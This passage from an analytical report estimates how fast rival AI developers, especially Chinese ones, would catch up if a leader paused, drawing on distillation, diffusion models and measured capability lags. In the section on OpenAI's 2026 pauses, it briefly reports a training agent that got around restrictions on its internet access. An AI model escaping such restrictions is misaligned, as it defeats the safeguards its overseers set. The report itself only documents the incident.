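These figures assume that the leader's model is as useful to the rival as it was to the leader. It might be less useful, since an outside customer cannot see the leader's code or adapt the model as freely. But a rival that rents the model also rents the chips it runs on, which eases any chip shortage of its own, though it still needs chips to train models and run experiments.

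How long the gap takes to close depends partly on the form of the pause. If the leader puts all its computing power into serving customers, as one of AI Futures Project's options would require, its best released model stays on sale during the pause, and rivals can buy better research tools than they could make. The leader could refuse customers who use its models for AI research, or withhold its best model. Either step would cost it revenue, and refusing customers works only if the leader can tell what they are using its models for.

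### When most ideas are shared

Followers can also get faster because the whole field does. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which corrects his 2019 argument, Kokotajlo adds a wind to his picture of two cars on a motorway ramp. If the leading project finds 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public discoveries, then nine tenths of the front car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically.

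The lag then shrinks before the leader has decided to pause. Kokotajlo compares keeping a three-year lead throughout such a period to extending a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

A large flow of public ideas also brings the follower's speed close to the leader's. In an example with invented numbers, both projects receive 90 public ideas a month, while the leader finds ten of its own and the follower finds five. If the leader stops when it is 300 ideas ahead, the follower is three months behind, because the leader was gaining 100 ideas a month. The follower gains 95 a month, so it catches up in 3.2 months. Although the follower finds half as many ideas of its own as the leader did, this adds less than a week to the three-month lag.

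One reader of the correction suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research, so a project could keep a larger share of its ideas to itself than in earlier periods of rapid progress. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but could not say whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of its lead. Another reader asked what happens if later ideas are harder to find, which Kokotajlo had not modelled. If each project does its own research, harder ideas add to the work for both, and the integral then implies that a follower whose lag has stayed constant still needs exactly that much time to catch up.

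Research done by others matters less to a leader that does much of the research itself. Kokotajlo thought a single company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still gain a decisive advantage.

The effect of public ideas during a pause also depends on who produces them. If most come from universities and other companies, they keep appearing after the leader stops, but only the follower uses them to advance. If most come from the leader, fewer appear once it stops.

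## What rivals lose when the leader stops

A follower that gets part of its progress from the leader slows down when the leader stops. The followers in the last section relied mainly on their own research, so most of them lost nothing when the leader halted. Real followers also read the leader's papers, imitate its products, train on its models' answers, hire its staff and sometimes steal from it. Progress gained in these ways is called diffusion. If much of a follower's progress comes from diffusion, catching up may take longer than the lag, because the leader is producing nothing new to draw on.

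Rivals keep progressing after the leader stops, because they have their own researchers and chips and the leader's existing work remains. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison doesn't hold for a pause, since a skier soon sinks when the boat stops. How much longer a halt makes rivals take to catch up depends on how much of their progress comes from the leader, and on how quickly they lose that part after the halt.

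### Two estimates for China

AI Futures Project says that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development. It argues that much of China's progress comes from diffusion, as Chinese companies distil American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal.

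The forecaster Peter Wildeford made a similar judgement in September 2026. He estimated that China was about six months behind the American frontier, but eight to ten months behind models of the class of Anthropic's Mythos, because China is also late in building up its computing power. He guessed that China would take 10 to 14 months to catch up fully if the United States stopped, because it could no longer distil ever better American models or learn from watching American algorithms improve. By his figures, a halt would add four to eight months to the six-month lag, but only two to four months to the eight-to-ten-month lag.

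Neither estimate is a measurement, because the United States has never halted AI development and nobody has seen how fast China would move if the United States stopped. The two estimates are close, but they rest on the same argument, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, want people to ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from America. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as research tools. A halt affects some of these much more than others.

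### Papers, products and people

After a halt, rivals can still read the papers the leader has already published. The leader publishes fewer new ones, but rivals lose little if it was already keeping its best methods secret.

One finding suggests that a follower near the frontier could manage without the leader's papers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to more computing power for training, and finds that shared algorithmic progress and developers' private techniques contributed modestly. Better techniques mattered most below the frontier, where the computing power needed for a modest level of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. The analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so it is weak evidence about the methods that have driven recent progress.

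A follower can also imitate a product without reading a paper about it, because rivals who see that something is possible know where to put their effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several developers followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training.

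When the leader stops, a follower can still imitate what the leader has already shown, but it loses the next demonstration, which it would need to go beyond the leader's level. But Epoch AI doubts that imitation can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they still have a lot to work out for themselves.

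Staff can change jobs during a pause as easily as before it. Recruits bring rivals what they knew of the leader's work when they left, including methods behind unreleased models. This probably helps American rivals more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI reports that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. A long pause could make researchers less likely to stay if they want to build better models and other companies are still doing so.

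The follower also continues to get chips and training data after the leader stops, because neither depends on the leader advancing. In *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, Lambert and Brand say that Chinese developers have gained much more computing power since their previous generation of models, partly by getting around export controls. They also think these developers have begun to buy training data and practice environments from outside suppliers. Chinese developers may even pay less than the Americans for the same material because they buy it later.

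### How much distillation is worth

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is widespread. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September it had counted more than 180 million messages to five Chinese firms over five months, according to Hindustan Times. Both counts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. They measure how much material rivals collected but not how much it improved their models.

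Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign to collect answers from its models, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new one within 24 hours. After a halt, MiniMax could keep collecting answers from the last model but would have no better one to switch to.

Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation might let a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power. It bases this partly on Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it probably accounts for only some of that reduction. Epoch AI thinks distillation only partly makes up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

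Others estimate the benefit in months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that without distillation China's lag of three to six months could almost double. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the lag at about nine months if the crackdown on distillation slows Chinese developers further. Both figures are for China's lag after it loses access to American models while the United States keeps advancing, so they can't be compared directly with the 10 to 14 months that Wildeford expects after a halt.

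People who train models themselves tend to think the benefit is smaller. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, explains why by comparing two stages of training. A developer first shows its model examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distilled answers are mainly useful in the first stage, while the second now accounts for more of the final performance. He adds in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes to the model's own attempts, which a rival's answers cannot replace.

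*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by someone at the AI company Zyphra, makes the same point with an example. DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. The result was less efficient and somewhat odd, but it worked. The post also argues that Chinese developers could pay Chinese experts to write examples, and that they use American models instead because they are cheaper. Zyphra also distils other companies' models, so the author isn't neutral, but the R1 example doesn't depend on the author's judgement.

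Distillation is also limited for the kind of work that matters most in automated research. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that copying the behaviour of a model trained by reinforcement learning works badly over long tasks. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found distillation in mainstream industrial use. But the Straits Times article on the review, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, says that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

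Some rivals would also lose more than others. Large technology companies can train on data from their other businesses, while independent developers such as Moonshot have fewer alternatives to distillation, according to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*. How long a leader can pause depends on whichever rival would catch up first, so the leader should be careful about assuming that this rival relies on distillation as much as the average Chinese developer does.

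### From borrowed speed to catch-up time

Gan turns the argument about diffusion into a formula. The follower's speed has two parts. Its own research adds a points a month. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G each month, so it adds a lot when the follower is far behind and almost nothing when it is close:

follower's speed = a + δG

After the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed:

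dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Separating G from time, as before, and adding up over the gap at the halt, G₀, gives the catch-up time T:

T = ∫ dG / (a + δG), from 0 to G₀ = (1/δ) × ln((a + δG₀) / a)

Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research on the day of the halt, δG₀/a. The formula then becomes:

**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ**

The lag comes from the same quantities. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, the leader was moving at the follower's speed, a + δG₀, and had taken G₀/(a + δG₀) months to open the gap. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag removes both the gap and δ:

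**catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u**

This is Gan's Proposition 1, which holds for constant research speeds. If a follower borrows nothing, u is 0 and its catch-up time equals its lag. If it borrows half its progress, u is 1 and catch-up takes 1.39 times as long as the lag, so a six-month lag takes 8.3 months to close. If it borrows nine tenths, u is 9 and the same lag takes 15.3 months to close.

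The formula is much less reassuring for an American company that pauses alone. If its closest American rival is three months behind and gets a fifth of its progress from the leader, the rival would need only about ten days more than those three months to catch up. Chinese developers would hardly slow down either, since they could use the other American companies' models and methods.

With accelerating research the formula no longer holds exactly, so Gan calculates the path numerically. In the main example the follower is six months behind when the leader halts at the start of the takeoff period. It closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month through diffusion, which provides 81% of its speed on the first day. It covers the first half of the gap in just under five months, but needs more than seven for the second half. By the end of the sixth month, when a follower that had kept pace would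 have drawn level, it still has about 39% of the gap left. (The halfway time and the remaining gap are calculated here from Gan's equation.)

### Working back from a year

Proposition 1 can also run backwards. Given a lag and a catch-up time, it shows how much of the follower's progress would have to be borrowed. Gan does this for AI Futures Project's estimates:

| Lag | Catch-up time | Catch-up time ÷ lag | u | Borrowed share of progress, u/(1 + u) |
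|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

Gan takes the 12-month figure from AI Futures Project and calculates what share of Chinese developers' progress would have to come from America to produce it, so the calculation can't confirm that China would need a year. With a four-month lag, the figure implies that Chinese developers get nearly all their progress from America, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence on distillation. With an eight-month lag, the share is a little over half.

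The same calculation for Wildeford's figures gives a borrowed share of 68% to 87% if the lag is six months. If the lag is instead his eight to ten months, pairing the low figures together and the high figures together gives only 37% to 51%. Uncertainty about the lag therefore matters as much as uncertainty about what happens after the halt.

Gan's main example assumes that the follower's own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. Outside estimates of computing power allow a partial check on this assumption. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, which puts China at about 6%. With Gan's square-root returns, China would have a quarter of the American research capacity, about twice what the example assumes. Gan also calculates that a follower with slightly more, 27% of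 the leader's capacity, would catch up in 9.1 months, with diffusion providing 61% of its initial progress.

This check suggests that a follower six months behind would catch up in somewhat less than a year. Chinese developers may move faster than that, because they have fewer customers to serve and can put more of their chips into research. But they could also be slowed by having China's chips spread over several companies that don't pool their work. The check is too crude to replace AI Futures Project's figure, but it is a reason for a leader to plan for less than a year.

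### Does the borrowing really fade?

Gan's result depends on diffusion fading as the follower gets closer. But diffusion could plausibly have a fixed delay instead, with every advance the leader makes reaching the follower, say, six months later. When the leader stops, six months' worth of advances are still on the way, and they keep arriving at the usual rate. The follower then catches up in six months even if all its progress comes from copying, because it has something left to copy until it draws level.

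The table compares the possibilities for a follower six months behind the leader. The middle row contains Gan's result, and the other figures are calculated here, keeping the follower's own research the same. In the last column, the leader halts at the start of the takeoff period.

| What happens to diffusion after the halt | Catch-up time with constant research speeds | Catch-up time with accelerating research |
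|---|---|---|
| Continues to carry the follower along the leader's path | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Shrinks in proportion to the gap | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Ends on the day of the halt | 29.5 months | 20.3 months |

A leader that halts but keeps selling its best model, as in AI Futures Project's simplest pause, moves towards the first row. Rivals can keep distilling that model until they approach its level, and they may have only just begun to do so. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came out too late to be distilled into two of the strongest Chinese models of mid-2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. He also says that developers often struggle to distil the strongest model and sometimes get better results from a smaller one. A pause would give rivals time to learn how to distil the strongest model well.

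The leader can limit distillation without withdrawing its best model, though. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's latest defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of revenue. Anthropic says the effect may not last.

There are also reasons to expect some fading. The methods that are easiest to copy probably spread first, and the best-kept secrets last. Distilled models also tend to fall short of their teachers. Epoch AI reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while smaller models distilled from it scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 55.5% with 7 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) But a distilled model can overtake its teacher. Interconnects says that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, and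 attributes much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company.

Public rankings don't settle whether diffusion grows with the gap. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, 10 of the 12 developers tended to improve most in categories where they trailed, as one would expect if it did. But the improvement was related more to a developer's own weakness in a category than to having an unusually strong rival there. Easy first improvements would explain that at least as well as copying from the leader.

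Safety research published during the pause could give rivals a new source of insights for improving their models. AI Futures Project wants companies to devote perhaps a quarter of their computing power to safety research and to publish the results, including any that help make models more capable. Publication removes the temptation to disguise capability research as safety research, because competitors, including Chinese companies, also benefit. The group assumes in its projections that safety research on this scale helps capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power devoted to them directly. A foreign follower could use the insights at once, while a paused leader would not use them until it resumed.

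AI Futures Project would let companies keep some code secret, such as code that reveals how a model is built. It also considers full openness about all research less attractive if the United States does it alone than under an agreement with China, though how much this matters depends partly on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

### What would slow a rival further

A government can lengthen the catch-up time by reducing the follower's own research or by reducing diffusion. Gan's Proposition 5 compares small cuts to each, assuming constant research speeds. Cutting the follower's own research by 1% adds 1% of the lag to the catch-up time, while cutting the diffusion rate δ by 1% adds 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag.

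With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut to either the follower's own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. If the lag is only four months, cutting own research by 10% adds 0.4 months and cutting diffusion by 10% adds 0.8. With an eight-month lag, the figures are reversed. A government that doesn't know the lag therefore doesn't know whether to focus next on chip controls or on guarding its companies' secrets. Conversely, if published safety work made the follower's own research 10% faster, a follower with a six-month lag would catch up roughly 0.6 months sooner.

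For larger cuts, Gan uses the model with accelerating research:

| Change for the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months |
| Own research a quarter slower | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion rate halved | 14.9 months |

The first two changes represent limits on chips, and the last represents better protection of algorithms and models. Halving diffusion helps most here, but the cuts differ in size and Gan doesn't estimate what any of them would cost. Blocking distillation completely would halve diffusion only if distillation made up half of it, and papers, imitation and staff may carry most of the leader's knowledge.

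### A stolen model

If a rival steals the leader's best model, the lead in capability ends at once, however long the lag was. The rival needs only the model's weights (its parameters) and enough chips to run it, and doesn't have to repeat any of the research. Stolen algorithms do less damage because the rival still has to train a model with them, but they help the leader's methods spread faster.

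During a pause, the leader's best model doesn't improve, so thieves have more time to steal it before the leader has anything better. Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign intelligence service has a 5% chance of stealing the model each month. The leader then has only a 54% chance of getting through a 12-month pause without a theft. At 2.5% a month, the chance is 74%. A leader with poor security can therefore rely much less on an estimated catch-up time of a year, even if the estimate is right about the follower's research speed.

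AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep a determined state out of their systems. It sees this as a reason to slow down, because if a company races to superhuman AI with today's security, China might steal the AI almost as soon as it is built. If American companies paused and put their effort into security, they might lose some of their present lead but have a larger one when they reached more dangerous levels of capability.

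## What has been observed about how fast rivals catch up

Nobody has yet seen a leading AI developer pause long enough to show how quickly its rivals would catch up. Researchers can only measure how long rivals take to reach a level that the leader has already passed. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). By this measure, Z.ai was six months behind.

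Those six months resemble a catch-up time, because they run from the day OpenAI reached a certain level to the day Z.ai reached it. But OpenAI kept releasing better models for Z.ai to learn from, so Z.ai would probably have taken longer if OpenAI had paused. A measured lag is therefore a cautious starting point for estimating catch-up time, though a rival might catch up sooner if it spent more once it saw a chance to take the lead.

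The lag also shows only how long Z.ai took to match the best American models of December, not how long it will need to match those of June.

### How far Chinese and open models trail

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score. Every model that has led the index since 2023 was American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

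Many of the strongest Chinese models have open weights (anyone can download their parameters), while the leading American models are closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore useful evidence of how far Chinese developers are behind American ones. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open models were an average of four months behind the best closed models. The average from 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

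Epoch AI measured the lag by taking the best open model available on each day and finding the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. This standard is generous, since an open model meets it by winning at least 5% of the comparisons when Epoch AI repeatedly resamples the test results. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag rises from four months to six.

The average gap in the same period was 8 points. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the best score on the index rose from 150 to about 159, or 1.1 points a month. At that pace, an 8-point gain takes roughly seven months (calculated here), so six months looks more realistic than four. Epoch AI also says its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

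Government testers have reported both longer and shorter lags. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released the month before, was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested only hacking skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

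The table lists the lags for GLM-5.2 only. The Artificial Analysis index figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), and the Epoch index figure is calculated here from Epoch's published scores.

| Measure | American model used for comparison | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| British tests, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
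| American tests, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| American tests, overall | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| British tests, simulated attack on a network | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (slightly better) | 7 months |

One model on one date can thus be anything from three to seven months behind. Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests, as CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview show:

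| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in public software projects | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting a program in another programming language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Turning known browser flaws into working attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% |

There is almost no gap left to measure on the mathematics and science questions. Mythos Preview scores nearly twice as high on the rewriting test, which CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train for it. Z.ai rated its own GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, which would put it about two months behind, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 at software engineering.

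The lag also tends to be longer on long tasks. In its main simulated attack, AISI had models work through 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and was not the best at hacking even at release. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from its 70 short tasks, because it has only a few such simulations. But automated AI research consists largely of long tasks, so a leader planning a pause should give more weight to the longer lags.

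None of these figures covers the latest large advances. AISI says that in April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. It does not claim to know whether open models will match them as quickly as they matched earlier advances.

### How often the lead passes between companies

Companies' leads look very short when judged by how often the top position changes, which is the usual evidence. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that models stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks.

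But Epoch AI counts changes in the leading model, and the new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. Its list of the longest leads includes OpenAI's o1-mini, which led for 96 days from September 2024, and its successor o1, which led for 98. OpenAI was therefore ahead for 194 consecutive days, or more than six months. By the scores in Epoch's table, only about half of the 17 changes put a different company in front.

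A more useful measure is how long another company took to match a given model. The next table shows these times, calculated for this report from Epoch's scores and release dates.

| Leading model | Released | First model from another company to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 84 days |
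| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 days |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |

Since 2024, rivals have typically taken about three months to catch up with the leading developer, which agrees with Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that paused alone could expect a rival to catch up in roughly that time.

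The shortest interval was the 23 days between Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2. OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.2 already, because it could not have built the model from scratch in that time. The interval therefore shows how close OpenAI was in November, not how fast it can catch up.

Small differences in score add some noise to the measured length of leads. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only clear differences. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 161.0, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.3 seven weeks earlier. OpenAI stayed ahead on the index, but the difference was too small to say confidently which model was better.

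### The year GPT-4 stayed in front

GPT-4's lead, the longest in the table, is the closest case on record to a frontier standing still. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and no model on Epoch's index beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.9 in February 2024. Open models took 16 months to pass GPT-4's score, which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also found that an open model needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

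Rivals took nearly 12 months to catch up with GPT-4, but this does not show that a leader who paused today would have about a year. Applying the case to a pause today would require knowing how far behind the rivals were at the start, and the record is poor. Epoch AI's table has no score for a rival at the time of GPT-4's release. Four months later Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.4, which was 6.5 points below GPT-4, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored only 116.7 in December. Epoch AI starts its comparison with GPT-4 because data on earlier models are especially sparse, so nobody can say when OpenAI itself had been at Claude 2's level. Without that date, the rivals' lag is unknown, and the case cannot show whether they took longer than their lag to catch up.

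The frontier may also have advanced in that time. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and Epoch's table gives no score for it. The scores are uncertain by several points, so Anthropic could have caught up some months earlier or later than they indicate.

Computing power probably explains much of the delay. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about five times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as Anthropic used for Claude 2, and 26 times as much as Meta used for Llama 2. Rivals needed time to buy chips, and the boom that followed ChatGPT made the money available. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay from the second quarter of 2026, says the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. A company that paused today would face rivals that already own enormous data centres.

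The GPT-4 case is weakest as evidence about AI-accelerated research. In 2023, AI tools made little difference to the leader or its rivals, and people did nearly all the research at every company. The case cannot show how fast a follower catches up when it lacks the leader's tools, or when it builds equally good ones as it advances.

### How fast a known level gets cheaper

A follower can spend less than the leader did. It can copy what worked without paying for the leader's failed experiments, buy newer chips, and distil models that did not exist when the leader began.

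The highest estimate comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In December 2025 the team estimated that the cost of reaching a level of capability someone has already reached falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures are lower and very uncertain. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* gives a tenfold annual fall in the cost of a level of capability, but does not separate the cost of training a model from the cost of using it.

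Individual models give some idea of which figures are plausible. Microsoft's Phi-4 passed GPT-4's score 21 months later using about a twenty-third of the computing power to train, which means the computing power needed fell roughly sixfold a year. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within 0.3 points of GPT-5 after eight and a half months with about a seventh of the computing power, a fall of nearly 15-fold a year. (Both rates are calculated here from Epoch AI's table.) Epoch AI marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and two hand-picked examples prove little, but they suggest that a fall of 16-fold a year is possible, while 60-fold would need stronger evidence.

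These rates can be turned into catch-up times. Suppose a follower can afford only a tenth of the computing power that the leader used for its last model. If the cost of reaching that level falls k-fold a year, the follower must wait until it has fallen tenfold:

**waiting time in months = 12 × ln 10 / ln k**

Any growth in the follower's computing power multiplies k by the yearly growth factor. The table uses the fourfold growth in Gan's model of the takeoff period. The threefold fall in cost is an invented low case.

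| Yearly fall in the cost of a known level | Follower's computing power stays the same | Follower's computing power quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 6.6 months |
| 60-fold | 6.7 months | 5.0 months |

If the follower's computing power keeps growing, the disputed difference between 16-fold and 60-fold changes the estimated catch-up time by less than two months. A low rate would change it much more.

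Like the measured lags, all the estimates come from years when the leaders kept publishing, releasing and selling better models. Some of the savings in computing power came from that, so the estimates may overstate how quickly a follower would catch up during a pause. If half of the progress stopped when the leader paused, a 16-fold yearly fall in the amount needed would become fourfold, and a follower whose computing power stayed the same would wait 20 months instead of ten.

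Running a model of a given level also gets cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later and was similarly good at short hacking tasks. The difference was much smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12. These prices include profit margins, and AISI says real computing costs may differ. A follower that can run its models cheaply can afford more automated researchers when it reaches the leader's level than the leader could when it first got there.

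### Does AI already speed up research enough to matter?

The argument that a follower will be slower because it has worse AI tools assumes that the tools make a large difference. At present they probably make a moderate one. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold speed-up of its research. In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues judged that AI was helping to improve AI, but not yet enough to keep the acceleration going by itself.

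METR more recently found a nearly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which points to a somewhat stronger effect. The finding does not contradict the system card, but it suggests that the threshold is close.

A twofold speed-up limits how much time a leader could gain from better tools. Suppose AI doubled the leader's research speed throughout a six-month lag, and the follower had the same research capacity but no help from AI. The follower would need 12 months to catch up. Real followers have their own AI tools, and if those made research 1.6 times as fast (an invented figure), catching up would take 7.5 months. For now, a follower's chip supply and its access to the leader's work probably matter more than the quality of its tools.

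*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* gives a similar account of how the present leaders got ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic had outperformed other developers for several years before AI could help much with research. The essay attributes this to an ordinary cycle in which early success brought in customers, investment and talented staff. It predicts that AI tools will widen their lead from 2026, partly because a company can use its best model before anyone else. When the essay appeared, for example, only Anthropic's own engineers could use Mythos for general programming.

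If that expectation is right, lags measured in 2025 and early 2026 will soon be a poor guide to how fast rivals catch up, because they come from a time when rivals lost little by having slightly older tools.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped part of its work twice in 2026, which looks like a chance to observe how fast rivals catch up. On 18 August it said it was pausing some work on its models, after finding that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in a coming model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also described "various degrees of misalignment" in the company's unreleased models. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary.

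OpenAI paused only part of its work. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, for two weeks the company stopped the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping.

The September pause went further. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September, the company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI later said the pause had put it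 at a competitive disadvantage, but this is weak evidence because the company was calling for limits on everyone at the time.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, between the incident and the announcement of the pause. Anthropic had finished the model before the pause could affect anything, so the release is not evidence that a rival moved ahead because OpenAI stopped. Because training alone can take about three months, most of what rivals release in the first few months of a pause is work they had already begun.

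The two pauses are therefore weak evidence about catch-up time. Two weeks is too short for a rival to build anything new. OpenAI was also not clearly ahead of Anthropic, so there may have been no gap to close. The pauses are better evidence about what makes companies stop and start again. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Neither factor has much to do with how far behind the rivals are.

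### What release dates hide

Almost every lag above compares the dates on which companies released their models. Companies have their best models before they release them, and the delay varies. In Epoch's table, OpenAI's o3 was announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on the index in March 2025 with 144.9 points, and the released version of o3 then scored 147.1. If the December version was about as good, OpenAI had the better model all along, and Google led only among released models.

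The correction is simple if one knows the delays:

**internal lag = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay**

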